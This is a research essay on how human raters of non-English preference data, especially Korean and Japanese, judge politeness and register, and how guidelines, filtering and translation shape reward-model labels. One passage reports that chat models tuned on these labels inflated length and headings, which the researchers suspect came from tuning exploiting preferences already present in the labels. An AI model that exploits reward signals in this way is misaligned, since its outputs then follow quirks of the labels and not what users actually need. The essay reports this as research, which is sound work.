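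However, six refusals are too few to establish a general rule. Only 50 of the 800 native-speaking teachers whom Alemi and Tajeddin contacted completed the survey. Some of the teachers in Iran left out comments, which may partly explain their shorter list of criteria. Earlier studies that Alemi and Tajeddin review also conflict on whether native speakers judge more harshly. A 1989 study found that they do, but a 1987 study found Puerto Rican listeners harsher than native English speakers, especially about pronunciation.

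In *Rater variation in pragmatic assessment*, ten people scored one another's written requests and then their own. Their language backgrounds may have affected their scores, but the results were mixed and the group was very small.

Second-language speakers may also misunderstand what an utterance conveys. Youn reviews several studies of this problem. In 1988 Bouton compared learners from six groups and found that their understanding of indirect speech depended on their cultural background and the type of implicature. In 2001 Roever tested 267 learners of English and found that more proficient learners knew more about implicature and speech acts such as refusals, whereas knowledge of routine phrases depended more on exposure to the language.

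Language proficiency may be a weaker guide to how well someone judges politeness than to how well they express it. According to Youn, Tada tested 48 Japanese learners of English in 2005 on requests, refusals and apologies, and found that their proficiency was more closely related to how well they performed these acts than to how well they perceived them. A high score on a general language test may therefore be weak evidence that someone can judge another person's refusal.

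In *Assessing pragmatic comprehension competence in Chinese*, 88 people from mainland China and South Korea took a listening test covering four broad kinds of speech act. Learners of Chinese understood some kinds much better than others. Living among Chinese speakers helped them understand some kinds but did not significantly affect whether they reached a native level. A second-language rater who understands requests well may therefore miss a hint or an indirect refusal.

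This research gives developers reason to be cautious about second-language raters, but it doesn't justify excluding them all. The studies report differences between groups, and an individual learner may judge better than an inattentive native speaker. The studies also don't establish how often fluent learners of Korean or Japanese would choose the wrong response in a preference pair.

### Three Korean raters, three sets of scores

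Youn shows how much native speakers can differ even when they share a profession. Three native Korean speakers aged 27 to 32 rated the Korean of 24 learners. All three had master's degrees related to language teaching, and two had taught Korean. Youn gave them a training manual and explained the criteria to each in person.

The learners refused, requested and apologised in 54 situations. They wrote their answers to 18 of these, recorded spoken answers to another 18 and did the rest as role plays with a Korean speaker. The raters scored every answer on six criteria, including formality, directness and politeness, for a maximum of 30 points. They knew nothing about the learners' ages or nationalities.

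| Type of answer | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Written | 26.9 | 22.1 | 19.0 |
| Recorded speech | 26.3 | 21.7 | 18.6 |
| Role play | 27.3 | 23.4 | 21.3 |

In Youn's study, Rater 1 gave the written answers an average of 26.9, while Rater 3 gave the same answers 19.0. Youn used a statistical method called many-facet Rasch measurement to place the raters' severity and the learners' ability on one scale. The gap between the harshest and most lenient rater was 0.51 units, slightly more than the 0.48 units between the strongest and weakest learner. In an exam, a learner's score could depend as much on who marked it as on the learner's ability.

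Most of this gap would disappear in preference pairs, but severity can still distort the pairs when a developer builds them from separate scores. If a different rater scored each response, the one with the more lenient rater may win for that reason alone. A very lenient rater may also give both responses full marks, which hides the difference between them.

The raters also had different biases by speech act. Rater 2 scored refusals more generously and requests more harshly than that rater's other scores would predict, and Rater 3 did the reverse. These biases were statistically significant but amounted to only about half a point out of 30. They would usually cancel out in a preference pair, because both responses to a prompt tend to perform the same act. The raters' biases also differed by type of answer, but none of those differences was significant.

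Disagreements about particular learners are more troubling, because they can change which learner ranks first. Raters 1 and 2 both gave their highest total to the same learner, whom Rater 3 placed third. Rater 1 ranked another learner 18th out of 24, while Rater 2 ranked that learner third and Rater 3 joint tenth. Youn's analysis flagged that learner's scores as unusually inconsistent, so this is an extreme case.

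Youn lists the total that each rater gave each of the 24 learners, so we can count how often two raters would have chosen the same winner from a pair. Of the 276 possible pairs, Raters 1 and 2 agreed on 72%, Raters 1 and 3 on 73%, and Raters 2 and 3 on 86%. Since the difference in severity does not affect these percentages, the raters must also have valued different things or applied the criteria unevenly.

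Many learners had similar totals, so small lapses could have reversed their order. But each total covers 54 answers, and errors on single answers tend to average out, so raters comparing just one answer from each learner would probably have disagreed more often. The scores also reflect qualities other than register, such as whether an answer contained enough information, so they don't show how often the raters disagreed about speech levels alone.

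### Why native speakers disagree

Raters' own accounts help explain such differences. Alemi and Tajeddin cite a 2011 study by Naoko Taguchi, in which four native English speakers rated requests and opinions produced by Japanese students. One rater was African American, one was Japanese American and two were Australian. In interviews, some said they had focused on the students' wording, while others cared more about the content and the strategy behind it. They also differed in how lenient they were, and some drew on personal experience to explain a score.

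Taguchi's study had only four raters, so it can't show whether nationality or ethnicity caused these differences. But it does show that native speakers can give different scores without misunderstanding anything. A blunt request with a good reason may satisfy a rater who values explanation and annoy one who listens for softening phrases. If those two raters labelled preference pairs, their labels would train the reward model toward different preferences.

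A shared rating scale doesn't ensure that native speakers apply the same standard. In *Variations in Rating Scale Functioning In Assessing Pragmatic Performance in L2 Chinese*, Li, Taguchi and Xiao (2019) had two native Chinese speakers score requests, refusals and replies to compliments by 109 learners. The six-point scale combined whether the learner achieved the purpose, whether the wording suited the situation, and whether the grammar was correct. The raters interpreted the scale differently, and its general descriptions missed distinctions between the speech acts.

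A preference label also combines several judgements. One Japanese response might have a misplaced particle but suitable honorifics, while another has faultless grammar but is too casual. Two native speakers may notice the same faults and still prefer different responses. An instruction to pick the more "appropriate" response would not specify which fault matters more.

Professional experience also affects native speakers' scores. Feng (2026), in *Rater Effects in Assessing Oral Production of L2 Chinese Pragmatic Performance*, recruited 72 native Chinese speakers. A third were experienced teachers of Chinese as a second language, a third were new to teaching it, and a third did not teach it. Half of each group lived in China and half in the United States. They all listened to recordings of American college students, gave each answer one overall score and wrote down their reasons.

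The raters who did not teach Chinese as a second language were less consistent than the experienced teachers. The new teachers were consistently harsher and commented more on linguistic accuracy. Experience may have taught raters to apply a standard steadily and look beyond grammar mistakes. But the experienced teachers had spent years listening to learners, which may have made them more forgiving of unusual Chinese. A chat model's response needs to suit its intended reader, who may not have had practice listening to learners.

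Inconsistent raters are a more serious problem for preference data than severe ones, because inconsistency doesn't cancel out. Feng's result suggests that ordinary native speakers, whom developers can recruit most easily, may produce noisier labels than specialists. However, Feng studied scores for spoken learner Chinese, and comparing two written responses side by side may be easier.

### Where raters live and how they learned the language

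A person can live abroad for decades and still be a native speaker. Feng found that raters in China were significantly harsher than those in the United States. Living abroad may change people's expectations, or people who deal with American learners may get used to their Chinese. The two groups' written reasons did not differ significantly in any category Feng counted, which suggests that the groups differed more in strictness than in their ideas about what is appropriate.

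Where a rater lives is therefore a poor reason on its own to reject them. It could matter more for expressions that have changed since the rater left, or for workplace language they never used as an adult. Someone who moved from Seoul to Los Angeles at fifteen may speak fluent Korean with their parents but never have written to a Korean client. Feng compared countries rather than ages at departure, so the groups were too broad to test this.

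Heritage speakers, who grew up hearing a language at home in a country where most people speak another, are harder for recruiters to judge because they may call themselves native speakers and sound like native speakers. Youn's 24 learners included seven people raised in Korean-speaking homes. These seven averaged 25.6 points in role plays, compared with 23.4 for the other learners, and 24.1 against 21.4 in recorded speech. In writing, the two groups were nearly equal, at 22.6 and 22.7.

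Raters of chat models mostly read text, so speaking a language fluently at home may not prepare them well. Family conversation also offers fewer chances to practise *hapsyo* than a job in a Korean office would. But the heritage speakers in Youn's study took the tests rather than rating others, and people can often recognise a suitable form that they would not have produced themselves. There were also only seven of them, too few to represent heritage speakers in general.

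Youn's three raters disagreed about which group wrote better Korean, so a developer who asked them would have got an answer that depended on the rater. On average, Rater 1 gave the heritage speakers' written answers 27.9 points and the other learners' 26.5. Raters 2 and 3 both scored the other learners higher, by 22.4 to 21.5 and 19.2 to 18.3 respectively.

### Age, race and other differences between raters

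Native speakers of the same age and profession can differ in how they judge politeness, and a wider population adds further differences. Pei and Jurgens (2023), in *When Do Annotator Demographics Matter?*, introduced the POPQUORN dataset to study these differences. They used Prolific to recruit samples of Americans that matched the US population by sex, age and race. For the politeness task, 506 people rated 3,718 English emails on a five-point scale, giving 25,042 ratings in total, an average of nearly seven per email.

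Black participants tended to rate the same emails as more polite than other groups did, so the difference can't come from some groups having received ruder messages. It could reflect different norms or different ways of using the scale. In a separate task, Black participants also tended to give Reddit comments higher offensiveness ratings. General leniency can't explain both results, since a lenient rater would find the comments less offensive. A tendency to choose higher numbers could explain both, and it would cancel out when the same rater chooses between two responses.

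In Pei and Jurgens's task about offensive comments, people over 60 gave higher ratings than middle-aged people, while men and women did not differ significantly. These findings concern offensiveness, so they don't show whether older people or women judge politeness differently. The emails were also in English, so the results may not carry over to speech levels.

Japanese and Korean raters could differ in ways that American categories would not cover. Occupation is a likely one, because some jobs require people to use honorifics with customers all day. Some Korean café staff, for example, announce an order with *keopi naosyeotseumnida*, "the coffee has come out", using an honorific verb for the coffee instead of a person. Teachers of standard Korean treat this as a mistake, but staff may choose it because a plain verb feels too abrupt in front of a customer.

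Region could matter too, since people may hear one set of endings at home and another in national media or at work. To measure any of these effects, researchers would need ratings of the same Korean or Japanese sentences from people of different ages, regions and occupations. A developer who records only that a rater is a "native speaker" could not check for these effects later.

### Telling an error from a difference in norms

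Researchers often treat inter-rater agreement as a sign of quality. Pei and Jurgens object that this assumes every item has a correct answer and that disagreement is a mistake. That assumption only partly fits politeness, because some judgements about honorifics are plainly wrong, while others depend on the community or on details that the prompt leaves out.

Suppose a rater chooses *dōzo itadaite kudasai* as the better way to invite a client to eat. That choice is an error because the verb is humble and so lowers the client. The rater may have overlooked the verb or may not know whom it lowers. In either case, the developer should not preserve the choice as a minority view.

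If a Korean user asks for a message to a new colleague of the same age, one rater might prefer *hapsyo* because the two have never met, while another might prefer *haeyo* because *hapsyo* would sound stiff between equals. Both can explain their choice in terms of the relationship, and each might be right in a different office. Choosing *hae* would be harder to defend, since nothing in the prompt suggests that the colleagues are already friends.

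The café worker's honorific falls between these cases. It is wrong in a Korean textbook, but it may improve a draft of realistic dialogue for a café scene in a novel. A rater who automatically corrects it there would be enforcing the standard when the user wanted an accurate picture of how people speak.

Raters' reasons help separate errors from legitimate differences in a way that consistency and agreement cannot, because several raters can consistently apply the same false rule. A rater who correctly identifies the form and the relationship but still prefers another speech level probably follows a different norm, whereas one who thinks *itadaku* honours the client has made an error.

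Even when both preferences are legitimate, the reward model can apply one of them to everyone. If 70% of raters prefer *hapsyo* for the message to the new colleague and 30% prefer *haeyo*, a chat model trained on their labels would lean towards *hapsyo* even in an office where everyone uses *haeyo*. Adding more native raters would only make the 70% estimate more precise. To get the right choice for that office, both the raters and the model would need to be given information about who will read the message.

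## Who rates non-English responses, and what are they told to look for?

NVIDIA has published a large set of multilingual preference pairs, along with the instructions its raters followed. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes 40,476 samples, each with a conversation, two responses to its last message, and a label. Most are in English, but 8,063 cover 13 other languages. Of these, 30.2% are in Chinese, 10.4% in Korean (roughly 840 pairs) and 7.0% in Japanese (roughly 560).

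The multilingual prompts come from conversations that people had with ChatGPT before April 2023 and chose to share. A Korean prompt in this collection is therefore something a user actually asked, and the earlier turns may show whom a message is for. Seventeen models generated the responses.

The translation company Translated recruited and managed the raters for these languages. Raters had to be fluent in the language they rated, so second-language speakers could qualify, and general fluency is weak evidence of pragmatic competence. Raters of science questions also needed a relevant degree, and raters of code needed experience as software engineers.

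Wang and colleagues also list where the raters were. South Korea accounts for 7.1% of the multilingual group and Japan for 4.4%, both about a third lower than the Korean and Japanese shares of the samples. For Italian, Vietnamese and Indonesian, the country's share of raters nearly matches the language's share of samples. Some raters of Korean and Japanese may live abroad, or those in Korea and Japan may each have labelled more pairs. The list doesn't link countries to languages, so it doesn't show which explanation is right.

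### What the guidelines reward

For each pair, three to five raters scored both responses on five axes and then chose between the two. None of the axes is politeness or register. The last column of this table is an interpretation of the guidelines.

| Axis | What raters consider | Would an unsuitable speech level lower the score? |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness and completeness | Accurate facts, and everything the prompt requested | Only if the prompt specified a level of politeness |
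| Coherence and clarity | Whether the response is easy to follow and consistent with itself and earlier turns | If the level changes partway or the phrasing seems awkward |
| Simple or complex language | How much education a reader needs to understand it | Probably not |
| Succinct or verbose language | Length, given what the prompt calls for | No |
| Helpfulness overall | Usefulness, including anything the other axes miss | If the rater thinks of it |

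Two checkboxes under coherence come closest to covering register, one for awkward phrasing or formatting and one for style changes. A rater could tick the second for a Korean response that starts in *haeyo* and lapses into *hae*. But a message to a bank written entirely in *hae* might fit neither box, because its style never changes and its phrasing may be natural for a message to a friend. Raters could also penalise good Korean by ticking the style-change box, because speakers normally mix *hapsyo* and *haeyo* in polite conversation.

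The overall helpfulness score gives raters more freedom because it covers any relevant quality that the other axes leave out. Raters consult it first when they choose between responses. A rater who notices that a draft would offend a client can lower this score. The guidelines therefore allow raters to consider register but don't prompt them to.

The guidelines specify how many points to deduct for a response in the wrong language, but they set no similar deduction for addressing a superior as a close friend. If the user writes in Chinese, raters take two points off the coherence score for a response in English and four for a response in Japanese. The guidelines explain that raters may assume the user is fluent in English.

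Wang and colleagues did adapt their guidelines for code, asking raters to check whether a program had enough explanatory comments and followed established coding styles. These raters mentioned length or detail in 38.0% of their reasons, compared with 31.3% for general English prompts. Wang and colleagues think the instruction about comments is the likely cause. If so, a similar instruction about speech levels might have drawn Korean raters' attention to them.

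Raters explained each choice in 10 to 50 words of English. The explanations averaged 144 characters in the multilingual part, compared with 215 across the whole dataset. That is long enough to say "too casual for a bank", but a rater explaining why an honorific verb lowers the client's status has to do so in English, which has no such verb. The person checking the explanation may also be unable to read the response.

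Wang and colleagues searched the explanations for common words connected with helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity. Their word lists don't include "polite", "formal" or "casual", so we can't tell from the search how often raters considered register. Counting those words in the Korean and Japanese explanations would be an easy first check.

### A pair that differs in honorifics

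Wang and colleagues did not test how raters handle pairs that differ only in register, so the effect of the guidelines on such pairs can only be inferred. In a simple example, the two Korean drafts to the bank's help desk both ask who handles new accounts, and neither contains a factual error. The casual draft ends in *damdanghae*, which is three characters in Korean script, and the formal one ends in *damdanghamnikka*, which is five.

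A rater who sees that *hae* is unsuitable for a stranger can give the casual draft a lower helpfulness score and choose the formal one. A rater who regards the ending as a small grammatical slip may also choose the formal draft, because the guidelines let small grammatical errors decide between two responses that otherwise look equal. Raters are told to ignore such errors in most other cases, so if the casual draft also contained one more useful detail, the second rater would choose it.

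A rater who doesn't notice the endings, or doesn't think they matter, will consider the drafts tied. The instruction for ties is to "slightly prefer the shorter one", which is the casual draft.

The tie rule can reverse the result of the earlier worked example, in which the indifferent 60% of raters split evenly and the formal draft led by 0.75. If all the indifferent raters follow the rule, the formal draft gets votes only from the competent raters, 0.4 × 0.95 = 38% of the total, and the casual draft leads by 0.49. The casual draft gets the majority once more than three fifths of the indifferent raters follow the rule, if the rest still split evenly.

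The same problem can arise in Japanese. "Eat" takes three characters in the plain form *taberu* and seven in the respectful and polite form *meshiagarimasu*. The rule helps when the plain form is right, as in a note to a close friend, but it applies no matter who will read the message.

The tie rule probably matters less than this example suggests. Most responses differ in content, and a few extra characters rarely decide which is shorter. Raters of the multilingual pairs preferred responses that were 3.6% longer on average. But close calls were common in the multilingual part, where labels cluster around "slightly better" for one side or the other, while labels in the English parts more often fall on "better". Wang and colleagues suggest that the multilingual prompts may have been easier, or that the two recruiting companies trained their raters differently.

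### How the final labels reach high agreement

The multilingual labels have a weighted Cohen's kappa of 0.857. Weighted kappa penalises large disagreements more than small ones. Values above 0.8 usually count as strong agreement, but Wang and colleagues processed the labels before calculating the 0.857 figure.

Raters chose from six scores, running from −3 if the first response was much better to 3 if the second was. Wang and colleagues dropped any sample that at least one rater had marked as having no valid response. For each remaining sample, they kept the three scores closest to one another and discarded the sample if those differed by more than two points. They then averaged the three scores and rounded the result. They credit this filtering, along with recruitment and quality control, for the high agreement.

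The table applies those steps to invented scores for the two bank drafts. Positive scores favour the formal draft. Competent raters mostly give a score of 2, while raters who consider the drafts otherwise equal give −1 because the casual one is shorter.

| Raters' scores | Three closest | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 2, 2, 2, −1, −1 | 2, 2, 2 | Formal draft is better |
| 2, 2, −1, −1, −1 | −1, −1, −1 | Casual draft is slightly better |
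| 2, −1, −1 | 2, −1, −1 | Sample discarded |
| 1, −1, −1 | 1, −1, −1 | Rounded to a tie and left out of training |

In the second row, outlier removal drops the two raters who understood the situation, and the remaining three agree perfectly. Removing outliers would produce some agreement even among raters who chose at random, because it keeps the scores that happen to be close together.

Filtering removes careless labels and disagreements caused by prompts too vague for any rater to resolve, but it can't distinguish a careless rater from the only one who recognised a humble verb.

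Raters can also agree without considering register. If one response in most pairs is more accurate or complete, raters who judge by accuracy will give similar labels. The kappa of 0.857 is also a single figure for all 13 languages. To show that the labels are valid for politeness, researchers would need each rater's original scores and pairs with a known correct speech level.

### How the labels changed a chat model

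HelpSteer3-Preference also provides evidence that a chat model can pick up features of the preferred responses. Wang and colleagues trained one reward model on the English parts and another on the multilingual part, then used each to tune the same version of Meta's Llama 3.3.

In the English parts, the preferred responses were 9% to 19% longer than the rejected ones. After tuning with the English reward model, the chat model wrote responses 3.4 to 3.8 times as long as before on three benchmarks. The length difference in the multilingual reward model's data was only 3.6%, and after tuning with that model, responses stayed the same length or became up to 5% shorter.

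Preferred multilingual responses had more than three times as many headings as rejected ones, and the chat model tuned on those preference labels used 43% to 117% more headings. It did not use more bold text or lists. Wang and colleagues suspect that tuning exploited preferences already present in the labels. The two sets also differed in language, prompts and training settings, so the comparison isn't a controlled test of raters, but it makes it more plausible that a small preference for one speech level could grow in the same way.

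The multilingual reward model also relied less on length. When both responses were short, both reward models picked the correct one about 85% of the time. Lengthening the wrong response lowered accuracy by 24.8 percentage points for the English reward model but only 6.4 for the multilingual one. A reward model that relies less on length is less likely to reward a polite response simply for being long.

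None of this shows how well either reward model judges politeness. Wang and colleagues tested them on RM-Bench and JudgeBench. Both benchmarks cover mathematics and code. RM-Bench also covers chat and safety, while JudgeBench also covers knowledge and reasoning. A reward model could score well on both and still prefer *hae* in a letter to a bank.

### Native raters with two criteria

Native speakers recruited as raters aren't necessarily asked to judge register. In *INDOPREF*, Wiyono, Anugraha and colleagues (2025) built an Indonesian preference dataset from 522 prompts, partly because most multilingual datasets start from text translated from English. Native speakers wrote many of the prompts from scratch and adapted others from teaching materials, articles and essays. Two groups of native raters judged five models' responses to each prompt, producing 4,099 preference pairs.

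The raters scored every response from 1 to 5 for relevance (how well it addressed the request) and fluency (correct grammar, coherence and naturalness), then picked an overall favourite. Wiyono and colleagues hoped that native authorship would help the data reflect Indonesian pragmatic norms, but they did not ask raters to score whether a response suited its reader.

Indonesian speakers express register partly through words for "you", such as the familiar *kamu* and the more formal *Anda*. A draft that addresses an unknown customer as *kamu* can be relevant, grammatical and natural-sounding. A native rater might lower its fluency score because it sounds wrong for a customer, or might leave the score unchanged because the sentence itself is fine. Raters can also object to the register through their overall choice, but the dataset doesn't record whether they did.

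The two groups agreed very closely on whether a response answered the question and less closely, though still strongly, on how it sounded. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance, was 0.965 for relevance and 0.862 for fluency. As Wiyono and colleagues acknowledge, the raters were few and came from a narrow range of backgrounds, so they may have overlooked the same problems.

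Some other datasets, such as CARE and MENLO, give cultural fit or native-like quality a more central place.

### Personal opinion instead of a rulebook

Raters can also work without detailed criteria. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (2025) presents Community Alignment, a dataset from Meta with 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India. About two thirds of the comparisons are in French, Italian, Portuguese or Hindi. Raters were told to rely only on their own opinion and ignore what the company or other people might value.

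Raters' personal opinion is a sensible standard when a response is addressed to them. A French user who dislikes being called *tu* by a chat model doesn't have to justify that preference. Personal opinion is less reliable when the user wants a message for someone else. A rater who enjoys being called *tu* may have to judge a letter to a landlord, where the landlord's expectations matter more.

The researchers confirmed that raters in France, Italy and Brazil were native speakers of the national language. In India, they assigned raters to Hindi or English according to which they knew better. Checking whether raters were native speakers would have been especially useful for Hindi, where they may have to judge which of three words for "you" a response should use.

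The recruiting company screened all raters for some English proficiency, and they read the task instructions and wrote their explanations in English. The paper warns that their preferences may not represent regions where people speak no English. The screening could also exclude people who use only their first language at work and know its formal registers well.

The quality checks mainly caught inattention and poor explanations. In one test, a user asked for a school science essay, but only one of the four responses was an essay, and the others were about a Mediterranean cruise, a recipe and a joke. Anyone who read the responses could pass without noticing which form of "you" they used. Auditors also graded raters' written explanations, and the researchers removed more than 350 people who failed several checks.

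Raters are also limited by the responses they can choose from, all of which Llama 3.3 wrote. The researchers prompted it for responses that represented diverse values but did not name any values or ask it to vary politeness. If all four responses address the user in the same way, even an expert rater can't express a preference for a different one.

*The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024) is older and has participants from many more countries, but about 99% of its text is in English. It recruited 1,500 people from 75 countries through Prolific and screened them for fluency in English. *PRISM-X* (2026) followed up with 530 of them, including 32 born in Chile and 24 born in Mexico; 42% of the 530 were born in the United Kingdom or the United States. The ratings from the Chilean- and Mexican-born participants can show how they judge English responses, but not whether a Spanish response should have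 used *tú* or *usted*.

### Volunteers on public arenas

Public arenas let users act as raters. On Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena, a visitor enters a prompt, reads responses from two unnamed models, and then votes for one, declares a tie or rejects both. The visitor has an advantage over a paid rater working through other people's prompts. If the prompt asks for a message to a boss, the visitor knows the boss, but a paid rater may have to guess what the boss is like.

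But the arena's public records don't show whether a voter knows the language well. *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (Chen, Zheng and Zhu, 2026) explains that in votes up to August 2024, the only identifier for each voter was a scrambled network address. One person could have several identifiers, and people on a shared network could have the same one. The most active 1% of identifiers cast 22% of the votes that Chen and colleagues analysed. In a language with few votes, a few very active voters could have a large influence.

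English also dominates. *Chatbot Arena* (2024) reported that 77% of conversations up to January 2024 were in English, 5% in Chinese and less than 2% in Japanese. A more recent sample of about 23,000 prompts, in *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026), was 58% English. The two samples were selected differently, so they don't establish a trend.

A public release from April to July 2025 contains about 136,000 votes. According to *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026), it includes no demographic information, and the most frequent prompt languages are English, Polish, Russian and Chinese. *Context-dependent agent evaluation with orthogonal equilibrium learning* (2026) counts 126 language labels in the same release but groups all but those four as "Other". That group includes both Japanese and Korean votes, although the two languages have different politeness systems.

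The language of the prompt is a poor guide to the voter's language skills. Someone learning Korean may write prompts in Korean for practice. An English speaker who needs an email in Japanese may ask for it in English. That vote would count as English even though the voter was judging Japanese honorifics, perhaps without being able to read them.

Voters' standards can also shift. Chen and colleagues found that, for pairs of models that had not changed, the share of voters who rejected both responses rose by 1.71 percentage points a month, with increases in each of the seven most common prompt languages. In 2024, however, voters who did choose a response picked the stronger model as often at the end of the period as at the start. This is a reason to ask raters which response is better rather than whether each is acceptable, but it doesn't show whether their choices about register were right.

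France's government-backed arena, Compar:IA, lets researchers study votes in one language. In *What Wins a Vote?*, Zilinskas, Farzana and Benavent (2026) examined 137,293 French votes and estimated how features of a response related to its chances of winning. With other measured features held constant, a typical difference in the amount of bold text was associated with 11.0% higher odds of winning, and a typical difference in vocabulary variety with 16.8% higher odds.

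The vocabulary result suggests that French voters respond to wording as well as layout, although the study can't show that varied wording caused the wins. Zilinskas and colleagues did not measure whether responses used *tu* or *vous*. Since the data include the full text, researchers could find messages to strangers and check whether voters rejected drafts that used *tu*.

Votes and paid labels often end up in the same training data. *MR3* (Anugraha, Hung and colleagues, 2025) combined HelpSteer3-Preference and arena votes with other sources to train reward models covering 72 languages. Where a source had no scoring criteria, GPT-4.1 wrote them in English. *MR3* also kept only examples that a large language model answered correctly under three combinations of English and the original language. If "correctly" meant matching the human label, this step would discard pairs in which native raters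 recognised the right speech level and the model did not.

### Chatbots and translation tools

A rater who consults a chatbot may submit its judgement instead of their own. Wang and colleagues let raters look up facts with a search engine but banned language-model tools, and both recruiting companies took steps to enforce the ban. Community Alignment removed raters who repeatedly submitted poor explanations or appeared to have written them with AI. These measures don't show how many raters used chatbots undetected, or how other laboratories supervise their own raters. Wang and colleagues note only that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI were still hiring human specialists, either directly or through other companies.

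NVIDIA's guidelines do not mention machine translation. Fluent raters should rarely need it to read a response, but some may use it to write their reasons in English. For *The Multilingual Alignment Prism* (2024), a study from the AI company Cohere, contributors wrote harmful prompts in their own languages to test a chat model, stated which dialect they had used, and supplied an English translation. The instructions barred them from using Google Translate for the translation, but this rule did not cover people comparing responses.

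A similar rule for raters would need to cover reading as well as writing. A rater who runs the two Korean drafts addressed to the bank through a translator may get the same English sentence twice, conclude that the drafts are equally good, and choose the shorter one.

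## What happens to politeness when preference data are translated?

A developer who can't find enough Japanese or Korean raters can reuse English preference data. The usual procedure is to machine-translate the prompt and both responses and keep the English label. If the English rater chose the first response, its translation becomes the preferred response in Japanese.

*MPO* (2025), a method for training chat models to refuse harmful requests in several languages, used translated preference data. For each harmful English prompt, the chat model wrote a refusal as the preferred response, and the rejected response came from an existing dataset. Google Translate then translated the prompt and both responses. The preference labels should remain valid after translation, because a refusal is safer than a harmful answer whether the translation uses polite or casual verb endings.

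*Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment* (2025) translated 3,000 prompts but no responses. In *CAPO* (Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal, 2025), the prompts ask for the translation of an English sentence. The rejected response is a raw machine translation, and the preferred response is the same translation after a human editor corrected it.

If the editor corrected a verb ending, the label carries information about register. But the prompts contain only a sentence and the names of two languages, so they don't show who is addressing whom. The editor may also have changed nothing. In one of the two sample pairs that Pokharel and colleagues print, the preferred and rejected German texts are identical. Their data cover eight target languages, but not Japanese or Korean.

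### One pair, two translations

Suppose a user asks for a text message telling their boss that they will be late. An English-speaking rater compares two replies and chooses the one that explains the delay. The table shows two ways a translator might render the pair in Japanese. *Okuremasu* is the polite form of "will be late", and *okureru* is the plain form.

| Version | Preferred response | Rejected response |
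|---|---|---|
| English | The train has stopped, so I'll be 20 minutes late. | I'll be late. |
| Japanese, same register | *Densha ga tomatta node, nijuppun okuremasu.* | *Okuremasu.* |
| Japanese, mixed registers | *Densha ga tomatta node, nijuppun okureru.* | *Okuremasu.* |

The rater chose for a good reason, but it was unrelated to politeness endings, which English verbs don't have. Suppose the reward model gives x points for explaining the delay and y points for a polite ending. When both translations are polite, both scores include y, so it cancels out and training raises x without changing y. The same happens if the translator makes both responses plain, although neither message would then be fit to send to a boss.

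When the translator makes the preferred response plain and the rejected one polite, the gap between their scores is x − y. Training widens this gap by raising x and lowering y by the same amount. The reward model therefore moves toward scoring plain endings higher in a message to a boss, although no rater expressed that preference. If the registers had been reversed, y would have risen. The model would then have moved toward scoring polite endings higher, which suits a message to a boss but not one to an old friend.

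These accidents would mostly cancel out if the translator picked registers at random. They add up if register correlates with something that raters like. A translator might, for example, use polite endings in long explanations and plain ones in short replies. Suppose that 5% of pairs mix the two registers and that raters prefer the polite response in 70% of those. If nothing else distinguished the responses, the reward model would give politeness ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85 points. The other 95% of pairs would not correct this directly, but the reward model could learn from them how much of the preference is due to length, which would reduce the error.

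No published study appears to have counted mixed pairs in a translated preference dataset. A developer could get a rough count by comparing the main verb endings of the two responses in each pair.

### Which register does the translator pick?

English sentences contain few clues about how formal a translation should be, and a model's guesses vary with the type of conversation. In *Beyond "To whom it may concern"*, Merx, Vylomova and Cohn (2026) used Google's Gemma 3 model to translate English sentences from CoCoA-MT, a benchmark that marks the formal and informal words in its reference translations. When given no instruction about formality, the model used formal Japanese in 36.8% of everyday chat, 26.7% of telephone conversation and 69.9% of call-centre dialogue.

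Those shares exclude translations with none of the benchmark's formality markers, and these may be the majority. In a related test, only 39% of the Japanese translations contained a marker. Still, the figures suggest that both kinds of failure could occur, with a dataset taking on a typical register for each topic and some pairs coming out mixed. If each response's register were independent of the other's, 42% of call-centre pairs would be mixed. The real share is probably much lower, because two responses to one prompt tend to resemble each other.

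A translator can also use a polite form where the listener needs a warm one. *Evaluating Communicative Success in Machine-Translated Conversation* (Haznitrama and Oh, 2026) gives an example from film and television subtitles in which an Indonesian speaker tells someone called Zhiya that they can't change the past. Google Translate ended the Korean version with *eopseumnida*, a verb form in the formal *hapsyo* speech level. The translation met only 2 of 23 criteria for success in that conversation, and the main complaint was that it sounded too cold.

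Business email seems to be easier. *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity* (Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel, 2025) used GPT-4.5 to translate five emails from an American employee to a supervisor. Fifty native Japanese speakers rated the politeness, directness and formality of each translation on a seven-point scale. Translations made with only the request to "translate the following email" averaged 5.52. Stating that the reader was a Japanese supervisor raised the average to 5.72, and adding advice on Japanese business etiquette raised it to 5.83.

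When the request didn't specify the reader, the model's translated emails were acceptable to most readers, and specifying the reader improved them only slightly. But each email was plainly a message to a superior, a cue that many prompts would lack. Without a specified reader, the translations also kept the American use of first names, adding only *-san* or *-sama*. The model switched to family names when the reader was specified.

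### English directness survives translation

Tenzer and colleagues expected the more detailed instructions to make the Japanese emails less direct, but found only small and inconsistent changes. Directness poses a different problem for preference data than Japanese verb endings do, because English labels contain no information about the endings but do reflect English norms of directness.

Suppose an English rater prefers "I can't come on Saturday" to "Saturday might be a little difficult" because the first is clearer. When the pair is translated into Japanese, the label still favors the blunt refusal, even though a Japanese rater might have chosen the indirect one. Tenzer and colleagues describe a similar misunderstanding in the workplace. A Japanese colleague who is asked whether a report will be ready by five o'clock may answer *kanō desu*, "it is possible", to signal doubt. An American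 would probably take this as a yes.

The translation in the Saturday example has no errors, so a better translator would not help. Only a new judgement from someone who knows Japanese norms could correct the label.

### Telling the translator who is speaking

Register itself is easier to fix, since a developer can tell the translator which one to use, a technique called formality control. When Merx and colleagues asked Gemma 3 for a formal or informal translation, it used the requested register in 95.0% of the cases they could score, averaged over eight languages. Guessing would give 50%. When they described the social situation without naming a register, accuracy was 93.1%. Japanese was the lowest of the eight languages in that test, at 84.8%.

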